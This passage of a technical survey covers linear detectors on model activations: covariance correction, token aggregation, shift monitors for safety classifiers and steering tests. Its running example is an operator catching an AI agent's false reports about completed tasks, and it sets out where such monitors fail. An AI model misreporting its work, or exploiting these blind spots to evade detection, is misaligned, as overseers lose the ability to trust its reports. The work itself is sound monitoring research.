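which is what $\Sigma^{-1}s$ gives if the correlations in $\Sigma$ are set to zero. The variances here come from positives and negatives together. In the earlier two-entry example, which has no correlations, this gives the same direction as the full correction.

Gao and colleagues also analysed how the penalty affects the direction, using a model in which activations are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction. The fitted weights have a part of length proportional to $\alpha$ along the true direction and a part of length $\sigma$ perpendicular to it, which is error. If two classifiers are fitted to independent samples, the cosine between their directions is about

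$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The accuracy also depends on the penalty only through the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\sigma$. In this model, the $\lambda$ that gives the most accurate classifier therefore also gives the most stable direction. A trade-off between accuracy and stability can appear when variances differ and entries are correlated, because a strong penalty may then make the direction stable but wrong.

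The experiments compared methods but did not measure stability across a range of penalties. On seven models and six datasets, which covered subjects such as sarcasm and hate speech, the ridge classifier averaged 87.4% accuracy at its best layer. A more elaborate nonlinear method reached 87.1%. A method that treats a concept as a distribution over directions was the least accurate, at 85.4%, but its directions were the most stable.

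To measure stability, they removed a random 20% of the labelled examples and refitted the classifier, repeating this 20 times. For the ridge classifier, the cosine between the resulting directions, averaged across layers, was between 0.87 and 0.98 on the models and datasets they report. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.39 to 0.47 that Scherbakov and colleagues found with eight stories on each side, because any two refits share about 80% of their examples and therefore most of their errors. If errors average out in the usual way, only a fifth of the error shows up as disagreement between refits. A cosine of 0.92 would then correspond to about 0.6 between directions fitted to separate samples, and 0.87 to about 0.35.

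The experiments used ordinary labelled datasets, so they don't cover the case of five positives. They give the operator a reason to regularise strongly but no way to choose the strength, because choosing it required labelled validation examples.

### Difference of means against other detectors

A more elaborate detector may not be worth the added complexity. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods of detecting 500 concepts in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They had a language model write texts containing each concept as positives, and used the Gemma models' ordinary responses as negatives. Each concept had 72 positive and 72 negative training examples, and about 72 test examples. Some of the test negatives were deliberately hard, such as texts that used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

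Difference of means had the highest average AUC.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Best sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labels | 0.917 |
| Counting words | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 |
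| Direction of greatest variance among positives | 0.652 |

The differences among the top three methods were not statistically significant, and their order changed between layers. At layer 31 of the larger model, difference of means fell to 0.921 while the linear classifier reached 0.942.

A classifier that used only word counts, not activations, scored within 0.03 of the best. Vocabulary alone must therefore have been enough for much of the task, and Wu and colleagues say that this baseline exploits statistical quirks of generated text. A false report of success may use the same words as a true one, so the operator would learn more from a test that depends more on meaning.

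They also added 3,600 negatives for each concept, so only about 1% of the test examples were positive. They measured the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The methods ranked in nearly the same order as before. This is encouraging, but they chose the threshold that maximised F1, which requires labelled positives.

The last row of the table shows that the positives varied most along directions mostly unrelated to the concept, as in the invented example where reports varied mainly in length. None of the twelve methods used an inverse covariance to correct for this. With 72 positives per concept, difference of means also estimated the offset much better than it could from the operator's three cases.

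### One score from many tokens

An operator usually wants one score for a whole report rather than one per token. Wu and colleagues describe taking the highest token score in their method section, but averaging the token scores in their results. How the token scores are combined can matter more than which direction is used.

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) used images and texts in which people had marked where each concept appears. They found that most tokens (small patches, in an image) inside the marked regions score no higher than ordinary tokens. Even at the best layers for a set of images, only about 40% of the tokens on a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. But most images containing the concept had at least one token above that level.

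The table shows the F1 scores for linear classifiers on a Llama model that handles both images and text.

| Data | Last token | Average of tokens | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

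The last token did about as well as a token chosen at random. Performance usually peaked when only the top 5 to 10% of the concept's tokens exceeded the threshold. Lower thresholds caught more of the concept's tokens but also caught too many others. Goldberg and colleagues chose the layer and threshold for each concept using labelled validation data, which an operator would lack. A version that fixed the share of the concept's tokens above the threshold at 10% still beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets.

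They explain the pattern by how attention works. Attention is the step in which a network updates each token with information from others. Write $s_i$ for the concept score of token $i$, and suppose that one part of the attention step both looks for the concept and writes more of it. The new score is then

$$s_i+\eta\sum_j a_{ij}s_j,\qquad a_{ij}\propto e^{\gamma s_is_j},$$

where $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants and the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to 1 for each token $i$. A token that scores high gives most of its attention to other high scorers, including itself, and so gains more than the rest.

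In an example with 20 tokens, one scores 3, one scores 1 and eighteen score 0, and both constants are 0.5. After one step the scores are 4.22, 1.31 and 0.10. The gap between the first and second tokens grows by 45%, and the gap between the second and the others by 21%. After too many steps, the top tokens all attend to the same few tokens and become relatively similar, but in the networks Goldberg and colleagues studied, the top scores first move further from the rest. They found parts of the attention step that behaved this way for every concept in every model. Disabling these parts reduced the gaps more than disabling randomly chosen parts.

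Averaging token scores dilutes evidence that is concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose that a report has 400 tokens, that ordinary token scores are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that four tokens in a false report score 5 higher. The average score rises by only 0.05, which is one standard deviation of the average, so the AUC is 0.76. Using the highest token score instead gives an AUC above 0.99. If the evidence is spread evenly, so that all 400 tokens score 0.2 higher, the average works better, with an AUC of 0.998 compared with about 0.65 for the maximum. An operator who doesn't know which case applies could try both rules on the confirmed examples. Even three examples may show whether a few tokens stand out.

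The maximum, however, gives more false alarms on longer reports. In the same example, a threshold of 4.06 gives a false alarm on 1% of honest reports with 400 tokens and nearly 10% of those with 4,000, because each token is another chance to exceed the threshold. The operator would need a threshold that depends on length, which is easy to set with a large background.

Averaging does even more harm when fitting the direction. With five false reports and 4,096 dimensions, averaging over each whole report mixes its four useful tokens with 396 others. Under the assumptions above, the resulting direction separates useful tokens from ordinary ones by only 0.17 standard deviations. If someone marks the four useful tokens in each report and only those are averaged, the separation is 1.65 standard deviations. Marking the 20 tokens takes a few minutes, whereas finding five more false reports could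 take weeks.

### Correcting for covariance

None of these experiments tests the constrained minimum-variance detector on a few positives and a large unlabelled background. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest trying covariance-corrected detectors in future work. Their 1,750 legitimate emails are too few to give an invertible 3,584 × 3,584 covariance matrix, so the detector would need shrinkage or more emails. Two other studies use the covariance of activations in related ways.

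*Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to detect responses that break an organisation's rules. A language model wrote compliant and violating examples for each of twelve kinds of rule. The researchers estimated the mean and covariance of the compliant examples (at most 80 per kind of rule) and kept the 15 directions along which these varied most. They whitened these directions and scored each new response by its distance from the compliant mean. They chose the layer and the threshold using a small labelled set of compliant and violating examples.

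This method is anomaly detection, because its score has no preferred direction. On a benchmark of dialogues, it reached an F1 score of 78% using activations from Qwen3-8B and 86% using Qwen2.5-7B. A fine-tuned detector reached 73%. Linear classifiers trained on the same examples and Qwen3-8B activations reached 64% when fitted to all rules together and 45% when fitted to each kind of rule separately.

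The comparison with linear classifiers is weaker evidence against them than it seems. The error rates for the larger categories imply that about 45% of the dialogues broke a rule, so flagging every dialogue would give an F1 score of about 62%. The classifiers may have ranked the dialogues reasonably well but had bad thresholds, and we can't tell from an F1 score alone. Rachmil and colleagues report no result for difference of means. Their closest method to an uncorrected baseline measures distance to the nearest compliant examples without whitening. In the same test, whitening beat this method by about 4 points on Qwen2.5-7B (82.2% compared with 78.5%) and 8 points on a Llama model (74.3% compared with 66.2%).

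Whitening all directions instead of 15 did much worse, scoring 67.2% and 65.8% on the same two models. One reason is that 80 examples are too few to estimate the variance of thousands of directions reliably. Another is that each extra direction adds chance variation to the score, even when the covariance is exact. If a violation moves the whitened activation by a distance of 3, the squared distance from the mean rises by 9 on average. The standard deviation of that squared distance among compliant responses is $\sqrt{2K}$ when the score uses $K$ directions, so the rise is 1.6 standard deviations with 15 directions and 0.1 with 4,096.

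A few positives could help more within the 15 directions than in the full space, where five positives give a separation of only 0.3 for a shift of this size. If the whole shift lies within the 15 directions, estimating the offset only there gives a separation of 2.6, compared with 1.6 from distance alone. But these directions are an odd choice, because they have the most background variance and the constrained detector puts most of its weight where the background varies least. In the earlier example with variances of 9 and 1, keeping only the direction of greatest variance would discard the better entry. In the dialogues, though, many violations do seem to show up in high-variance directions, at least at layers chosen for that purpose with labelled examples.

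Rachmil and colleagues also got an AUC of 0.84 when they used a separate covariance for each of the twelve kinds of rule, but only 0.67 when they used one covariance for all of them. This is the pooled-background problem described earlier.

The other study compares directions by their effect on what a model writes, and reports no detection results in its main comparisons. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start with labelled examples of several concepts. They measure every activation from the average of all the concept means. For each concept they then compute a *scatter matrix* $S$, which is its covariance plus the product of its mean displacement with itself. For the target concept $t$ they form

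$$A_t=S_t-r\,\overline{S},$$

where $\overline{S}$ is the average scatter of the other concepts and $r$ sets how strongly to penalise it. They keep the directions in which $A_t$ is largest and remove the rest from the target's mean displacement. What remains should be specific to the target.

The operator could not use this method unchanged. With only two classes, false reports and background, the two means are equally far from their average in opposite directions, so their displacement from it adds the same term to both scatter matrices. If $r=1$, the subtraction cancels this term and leaves only the difference between the two covariances. That difference is zero if both classes vary in the same way, and otherwise three false reports are far too few to estimate it.

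With several labelled concepts, however, adding the corrected directions to a model's activations produced the intended concepts more effectively than adding the uncorrected difference of means, on all three models and four sets of concepts. Xenos and colleagues also tested examples that shared an irrelevant topic, by drawing about 90% of the examples for ten concepts from one cluster of topics. The uncorrected direction then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its score for producing the concept fell by 46% compared with a balanced set. For the corrected direction, the cosine was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%.

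An operator whose three confirmed false reports all concern email clean-ups faces the same problem. In principle, the constrained detector can correct for this using unlabelled data alone, if topics vary a lot in the background. Suppose the first entry of each activation vector follows the topic and has variance 25, while the second has variance 1. The true offset of false reports is $(0,3)$, but the skewed examples give an estimate of $(5,3)$, which has a cosine of 0.86 with the topic direction. Difference of means then has a separation of 0.36. The constrained detector uses weights proportional to $(0.2,\,3)$ and reaches 2.85, close to the ideal of 3. Repeating the spam experiment with positives from a single kind of spam would test whether real activations behave this way.

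## Experiments in which the background changes

When ordinary use changes, an operator may have labelled examples from several settings, unlabelled activations from the new setting, or only the old data. Researchers have tested detectors in all three situations, mostly on images. Most of the tests measured only how well a detector ranks inputs, so they don't show whether a threshold set before the change would still work after it.

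### Labelled examples from several environments

A direction found in one dataset often fails in another. *Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts* introduces a method for this problem called Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE). It uses data from several environments, meaning datasets or contexts that differ in ways unrelated to the concept. It splits the concept's representation into one direction that all the environments share and further directions that are specific to each. In the notation used here, the offset in environment $e$ becomes

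$$s_e=s_0+u_e,$$

where $s_0$ is the shared part and $u_e$ the specific part. Suppose false reports differ from honest ones by $(3,2)$ in email tasks and by $(3,-2)$ in calendar tasks, and activations have variance 1 in every direction. The shared part is $(3,0)$. Difference of means fitted to email tasks has a separation of 3.6 there but only 1.4 on calendar tasks, while the shared direction has a separation of 3 on both.

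CARE was tested on subject-verb agreement and harmful prompts, using datasets where the concept was correlated to varying degrees with features of the environment. Detection and intervention both remained robust when the background changed. A fitted model also shows whether a concept needs one direction or several.

Such a correlation can do more damage than a difference in offsets. Suppose falsehood always shifts activations by $(3,0)$ and email tasks shift them by $(0,6)$. If 90% of the confirmed false reports but only 10% of the background come from email tasks, the estimated offset is $(3,\,4.8)$, which points mostly along the email direction. The table shows what happens if the proportions later reverse. The last column gives the false-positive rate after the reversal at a threshold originally set to give 1%.

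| Detector | AUC before | AUC after | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.97 | 0.17 | 9% |
| Constrained minimum-variance | 0.99 | 0.74 | 9% |
| Offset measured within each kind of task | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1% |

The constrained detector still ranks examples well enough to be useful, for the same reason as in the earlier example where the positives shared a topic, but its threshold fails. Re-estimating the covariance would not improve the ranking, because a background with 90% email tasks has the same variance as one with 10%.

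The operator can get the result in the last row without labelled negatives by taking the activation for each confirmed false report and subtracting the average background activation for the same kind of task. This works even if every confirmed case comes from an email task. But the part $u_e$ specific to calendar tasks would remain unknown until somebody confirmed a false report in a calendar task.

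How much of an offset is shared may depend on where in the network the operator measures it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared vectors for the same concept taken from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. *Function vectors*, which drive a model's performance when it learns a task from examples in its prompt, were nearly perpendicular across the two formats. They also took vectors from other parts of the network, which they selected for having a structure that stayed the same across formats, and these vectors grouped by concept instead.

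A detector made by averaging the offsets from different formats can still work when there are few formats. The average of two perpendicular offsets of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so if variance is equal in every direction, a separation of 3 falls only to 2.1. With ten such offsets, all mutually perpendicular, the cosine is 0.32 and the separation falls to 0.9.

### Unlabelled data from the new setting

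Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, built a detector for the shift itself. They started with 1,000 images known to be ordinary and an unlabelled pool, half ordinary and half shifted. In their main test, the ordinary images came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the pool held 14,000 images. The operator could use stored activations from before the change as the known ordinary examples, and would have plenty of them.

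The method works on activations from a middle layer of an image network. It starts an ordinary set with the 30 pool images closest to the known ordinary ones, and a shifted set with the 30 furthest away. In each round, it measures every remaining image's average distance to its nearest neighbours in both sets, then adds the 1,500 clearest cases to each. When the process stops, a small network learns to separate the two sets.

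Using the unlabelled pool greatly improved detection. On a newly collected version of ImageNet that closely resembles the original, 14 methods for detecting unusual images without the pool had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.59. The method of Gabetni and colleagues, which uses the pool, reached 0.96, close to the 0.97 of a classifier trained with full labels.

But a detector fitted to one kind of shift was often poor at finding another. The table gives the AUC for every pairing of the shift a detector was fitted to and the shift it was tested on. The diagonal shows the results when the two were the same.

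| Fitted to | New photographs | Paintings and sketches | Generated images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Paintings and sketches | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Generated images | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Corrupted images | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Noise and blur were the easiest shift to detect, but the detector fitted to them transferred worst, probably because it relied on signs of image damage that the other shifts lack. An operator would have to refit this method to each new pool.

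These AUCs measure how much the ranking worsens. Gabetni and colleagues also report false-positive rates, but they reset the threshold for each test set so that it catches 95% of the shifted images. The rates therefore don't measure how well an old threshold would work. One of them, 0.36%, must be a mistake, because a detector that catches 95% of shifted images with so few false positives has an AUC of at least 0.946, and the reported AUC is 0.910.

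The rule for when to stop adding images has a weak theoretical basis, so the case for the method rests on its experimental results. The rule tracks the entropy of the shifted set's covariance, which is high when variance is spread evenly over many directions, and stops when the entropy falls. Gabetni and colleagues claim to prove that adding a few ordinary images to the shifted set always lowers this entropy. This is true if the shifted images vary equally in every direction, but not in general. Suppose both kinds of image have variance 9 in the first entry and 1 in the second, and their means differ by 4 in the second entry. If 10% of the shifted set is ordinary images, the second variance rises to 2.44, which makes the variances more even and raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.52.

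Those results are sensitive to the number of seeds. Starting with 100 seeds instead of 30 lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.72 on paintings and sketches, and from 0.96 to 0.50 on the new photographs. An operator without labels from the new setting would have trouble noticing this failure. The share of shifted images mattered less. The average AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.92 when 5% of the pool was shifted instead of half.

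If the method worked on activations, it could separate new customers' reports from old ones, and the operator could then estimate a covariance for each group. This would avoid pooling the backgrounds, which reduced separation from 1.05 to 0.63 in the earlier example. The method would not show which of the new reports were false, because that requires the conditions on overlap and separability described earlier.

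### Preparing for a change without new data

Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, tried to make a detector of manufacturing defects robust to new lighting and backgrounds before seeing any images taken under the new conditions. They made altered copies of normal images, changing the brightness, contrast or colour temperature in some and replacing the background in others. Each copy shows the same object as its original. If $c$ is the contribution of the object to the activation and $a$ that of the imaging conditions, then

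$$x'-x=(c+a')-(c+a)=a'-a.$$

The object cancels, and only the effect of the alteration remains. This is approximate, because a network does not simply add the two contributions.

Comparing each image with its altered copy isolates the imaging conditions, whereas comparing different images does not. Suppose differences between objects give one entry of the activations a variance of 100, and differences in lighting give another a variance of 4. The images vary most along the first entry, but the originals differ from their copies only along the second. Cao and colleagues averaged the products $(x'-x)(x'-x)^\top$ over many images and kept the 16 strongest directions for each of the two kinds of alteration. They did not subtract the mean difference first, since brightening an image may move most activations the same way, and subtracting the mean would discard that movement.

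They removed these 32 *nuisance directions* from each 768-entry activation $x$ by computing $x-VV^\top x$, where the columns of $V$ are the 32 directions. The detector uses a second network, trained on normal images to reproduce the first network's activations. A large mismatch between the two networks suggests a defect.

On images of aircraft engine blades, Cao and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.867 to 0.905 by removing nuisance directions estimated from ordinary variation. When they estimated the directions from the differences between original images and altered copies, the AUC was 0.910. So most of the gain came from removing high-variance directions, regardless of how they were estimated. The AUC was 0.956 for new backgrounds and 0.917 for new lighting, but 0.860 for new viewpoints, which the altered copies did not imitate. On another dataset, removing nuisance directions also helped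 with blur and noise, although none of the copies had been blurred or made noisy.

The overall AUC averages four AUCs, each calculated within one imaging condition. It shows better ranking within each condition, but not whether an old threshold would still work.

Removing nuisance directions also removes some of the evidence of defects. For the engine blades, the 32 directions contained 58% of the squared length of the average difference between defective and normal patches, whereas a random set of 32 would contain about 4%. Removal still improved Cao and colleagues' results because it also reduced much of the irrelevant variation, but it might hurt a linear detector more than it helps.

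Suppose the same 58% of a false-report offset lies along a single nuisance direction, with variance 1 everywhere and a separation of 3. Removing that direction immediately lowers the separation to 1.94, which is worthwhile only if the variance along it later rises above about 3.4. If the variance rises to 9, the separation is 1.26 for the original detector, 1.94 for the detector with the direction removed, and 2.09 for a constrained detector refitted to the new background. Removal is therefore useful until new data arrives, after which refitting is better.

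The operator could translate honest reports into Finnish before the first Finnish customer arrives, or rewrite them at different lengths, and use the differences in activations between the versions. This requires no false reports, but the translations may lack some features of real Finnish reports.

The choice of layer can also help. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, questioned the common use of a network's last layer when the data may shift, and favoured intermediate layers. Gabetni and colleagues found that ordinary and shifted images were also easiest to tell apart in the middle layers. A middle layer may therefore be better both for detecting the concept and for noticing that the background has changed.

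### Concept examples from another task

Sometimes the only labelled examples come from a different task. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that score concepts such as "yellow belly" and then use those scores to identify, say, a bird's species. Few bird datasets have labels for such concepts, so developers often fit the concept detectors to a general collection of labelled pictures.

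High accuracy at identifying species is poor evidence that the detectors recognise their concepts, because random directions can also give high accuracy. For example, if activations vary in only 50 dimensions, scores along 50 random directions are generally enough to reconstruct the activations exactly. The final classifier can then identify the species even if the scores don't measure the concepts they are named after.

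Schmalwasser and colleagues instead bound the error of the concept scores on the new task:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}\le\text{error}_{\text{old}}+\tfrac12 d+\Omega+\lambda.$$

Here $d$ measures how different the two sets of inputs are, $\Omega$ accounts for limited data, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single rule for both tasks. They estimate $d$ by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. They report that, on real and synthetic image benchmarks, their measures revealed failures that ordinary accuracy did not show.

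They treat $\lambda$ as negligible because they assume the concept has the same relation to the input in both tasks. If the network represents the concept differently on the new task, comparing only the inputs could miss this.

The bound may also be too loose to be useful for high-dimensional activations. If a classifier can tell the datasets apart perfectly, $d$ reaches its maximum of 2, and the bound allows an error of 1, the worst possible for scores between 0 and 1. The detector may still work well in this case. For example, if the background moves a long way along an entry with zero weight, the new background is easy to tell apart from the old one, but every concept score stays the same.

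The error in the bound reflects both ranking and calibration, so an operator needs to look at the scores to tell which one has failed.

### Monitoring the scores

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that raises an alarm when a classifier's scores change. It keeps the most recent 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed set from before the change, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

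$$D=\max_t\left|F_{\text{recent}}(t)-F_{\text{reference}}(t)\right|,$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of scores at or below $t$. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of prompts without a shift, recorded the highest value of $D$ in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

The test covered four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift, with 800 runs. The monitor detected the shift in 86.8% of runs, where a detection counted only if the monitor also raised no false alarm on a matching stream without the shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Depending on the classifier, 2.0% to 9.5% of new streams without a shift had a false alarm. Mixed production traffic multiplied the false-alarm rate by 5.4 unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic.

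These results show that the monitor detects changes in scores but, as Leong points out, not that it detects when a classifier gets worse. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have triggered the alarm.

The invented detector from the beginning shows which changes such a monitor can detect. For a single comparison between two sets of 100 scores, $D$ must exceed about 0.19 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and continuous monitoring requires a higher value. The table assumes that 1% of reports are false.

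| Change | Effect on the detector | Expected gap $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by 1 | Same ranking, more false alarms | 0.38 |
| The spread of all scores doubles | Worse ranking, more false alarms | 0.16 |
| False reports score like honest ones | No ranking left, same false-alarm rate | 0.007 |

The monitor would quickly detect the first change, which a new threshold can fix. It would often miss the second with a window of 100, but a window of 1,000 lowers the 5% level to about 0.06. The third change is the worst of the three, and no practical window would reveal it.

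### Resetting the threshold

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adjust the classifier's decisions with *conformal prediction*, which uses labelled calibration examples to choose a set of plausible labels for each new prompt. The set is built to contain the correct label with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label.

When the inputs change, the method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompts. The ideal weight is

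$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

which Leong estimated by training a classifier to tell old activations from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, this classifier separated old from new perfectly. Every calibration example then looked equally unlike the new prompts and received the minimum weight. Since equal weights have the same effect as no weights, the cutoff did not adapt to the new prompts, and nothing signalled the failure.

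Reducing the activations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised the share of prompts from a later period whose correct label was among the plausible ones. The share rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and by 20.5 points for Google's ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this test for the other kinds of shift. The adjustment changes only the cutoff, so it cannot correct a worse ranking.

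An operator who wants to keep the alarm rate at 1% can more simply move the threshold to the top 1% of recent scores. This requires no labels or weights, but it can greatly reduce recall if the scores rose because more reports are false. Suppose false reports suddenly make up 20% of all reports, and their scores still follow a normal curve with mean 2. Restoring a 1% alarm rate raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.65 and reduces recall from 37% to 5%. Somebody should therefore check some of the new high-scoring reports before resetting the threshold.

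### When the network changes

Retraining a network can also change its activations, even if the inputs stay the same. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a direction associated with reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. The average cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.45. Separately trained linear classifiers showed a broadly similar pattern across layers.

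If the new direction were the best one and variance were equal in every direction, a detector that kept the old direction would retain 45% of its separation. A separation of 3 would fall to 1.35, and the AUC would fall from 0.98 to 0.83. Sampling error may explain some of the difference between the directions, though, since Scherbakov and colleagues found cosines about as low between directions fitted to separate small samples in the same network.

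Retraining the network is easier to handle than a change in the concept between customers, if the operator has kept the original texts. The operator can then run the confirmed false reports and a sample of ordinary reports through the retrained network to compute a new offset, mean and covariance. The confirmed labels still apply because they describe the reports, not the activations.

### When the labels change but the inputs do not

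A test for any change in the inputs will also flag harmless changes. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor meant to respond only to changes that reduce accuracy. It works with prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which take a table of labelled rows as input and predict the labels of new rows without further training.

The monitor briefly trains the last part of the network to predict the correct labels of a small set of old examples and, at the same time, to make predictions on a new, unlabelled batch that differ from the network's original ones. If the new batch resembles the old data, these goals conflict, and the error on the old examples stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the network can change its predictions on that batch while still fitting the old examples, so the error falls. The monitor repeats this with $K$ batches of old data in place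 of the new batch, and raises an alarm if the error on the old examples was unusually low with the new batch.

On 14 datasets, the monitor matched or outperformed 15 alternatives at detecting harmful shifts, and it had the best trade-off on harmless ones. A harmful shift is one that lowers accuracy, which could come from worse ranking or a badly placed decision boundary. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the monitor works for large enough shifts, but the condition in their proof did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they estimated it. On nine of those ten, the conflict between the two goals weakened under shift, as their explanation requires.

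A second result in the same paper limits false alarms. If the new inputs follow the same distribution as the old ones, the probability of an alarm is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{1}{K+1},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen alarm level. With $\alpha=5\%$ and 99 old batches, the limit is 6%. The same formula exposes a blind spot, because the monitor never sees the new labels. Suppose the inputs stay the same but every label in a two-class problem flips. A network that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time, yet the probability of an alarm is still at most 6%. No monitor that sees only the inputs, or anything calculated from them, can avoid this.

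The argument applies exactly to activations if the network and its inputs stay the same. For example, a company might decide that archiving an email no longer counts as deleting it. Some reports that used to be honest would then be false, but their activations would not change. The operator can at least find out about such a decision and relabel the stored reports.

In other cases, the concept's direction changes along with the inputs, as in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed. A monitor might have detected that the conversations were unusual, but unlabelled activations alone could not have shown that the direction for factual correctness had reversed.

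## Intervention experiments on the directions found

A detector can rank false reports well even if its direction is poor evidence of how the network represents falsehood. This matters when the operator wants to do more than flag false reports, such as change the network's behaviour or find evidence that the network represents its own report as false. Researchers test whether a direction is suitable for these uses by changing activations along it and observing the effect on the output.

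### Why the detecting direction tilts

The best direction for detecting false reports is $\Sigma^{-1}s$, as derived earlier, but false reports differ from the background along $s$. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why this distinction matters to brain researchers, who often fitted a classifier to recordings and assumed that large weights marked the regions involved. The paper calls $\Sigma^{-1}s$ a *filter* and $s$ a *pattern*.

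Their simplest example has two measurements, one of which contains the signal plus a heartbeat and the other only the heartbeat. In the operator's case, suppose the first entry of an activation rises with falsehood $f$ and with report length $\ell$, while the second rises only with length:

$$x_1=f+\ell,\qquad x_2=\ell.$$

Then $x_1-x_2=f$, so the weights $(1,-1)$ recover falsehood exactly. Falsehood has no effect on the second entry, but that entry gets a weight of the same size as the first because subtracting it cancels the effect of length on the first entry.

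The tilt arises because the weights have to respond strongly to falsehood and also ignore length. If they only had to respond strongly to falsehood, they would point along the offset, $(1,0)$, which is the difference of means. Length moves activations along $(1,1)$, so the weights should be perpendicular to $(1,1)$ to ignore it. Adding this requirement turns them to $(1,-1)$.

An irrelevant entry can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two groups differ by 3 in the first entry and not at all in the second, and

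$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.02&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}s\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second entry has twice the weight of the first, and using it raises the separation from 2.97 to 4.63.

Multiplying $w$ by the covariance recovers the offset's direction, as noted earlier. Haufe and colleagues prove more generally that any linear detector has a unique matching pattern,

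$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\text{variance of the scores}},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data. This is the covariance of each entry with the score, divided by the score's variance. In the last example it points along $(1,0)$, as it should. But an operator who fits $w$ to an offset estimated from three false reports and then applies the formula gets that same estimate back, errors included.

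The filter and the pattern are parallel only if $\Sigma s$ is a multiple of $s$. Equal variance in every direction guarantees this. Haufe and colleagues give uncorrelated measurements as the condition, which is not quite right. The measurements in the earlier example were uncorrelated, with variances 9 and 1, yet the offset $(1,1)$ and the weights $(0.1,0.9)$ were not parallel.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same divergence in image networks. The researchers added artificial concepts to pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how the activations moved. At every convolutional layer of one network, on three datasets, difference of means matched this movement better than the weights of a linear classifier did, but the classifier was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it. The closer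 match partly follows from how the movement was measured, because averaging the differences between pictures with and without a timestamp is itself a difference of means. The classifier's better separation shows that the tilt is useful for detection in real networks.

The tilt can reverse a conclusion about influence. Suppose a network's output is $x_1-x_2$, and the concept has the offset $(3,0)$ and the filter $(1,2)$ from the example above. A step along the offset raises the output, but a step along the filter lowers it, since $1-2=-1$. The concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues are classifier weights, so their measure of influence can have the wrong sign for the same reason. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) therefore estimates two directions per concept. It uses the decoding direction to work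 out what an activation contains and the encoding direction to assess the concept's influence on predictions.

### Detecting, steering and silencing

Even the true offset need not be a direction that the later layers use. For a small change $\delta$ in an activation, the output changes by about $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the output. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1. Two interventions test whether the output depends on it:

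- *Steering* subtracts $\alpha v$ from the activation, which changes the output by about $-\alpha\,g^\top v$.
- *Silencing* removes the activation's whole component along $v$, which changes the output by about $-(v^\top x)\,g^\top v$.

The experimenter can make $\alpha$ as large as needed, but the activation fixes $v^\top x$. A large $\alpha$ may therefore change the model's behaviour even if the direction $v$ contributes little in normal operation.

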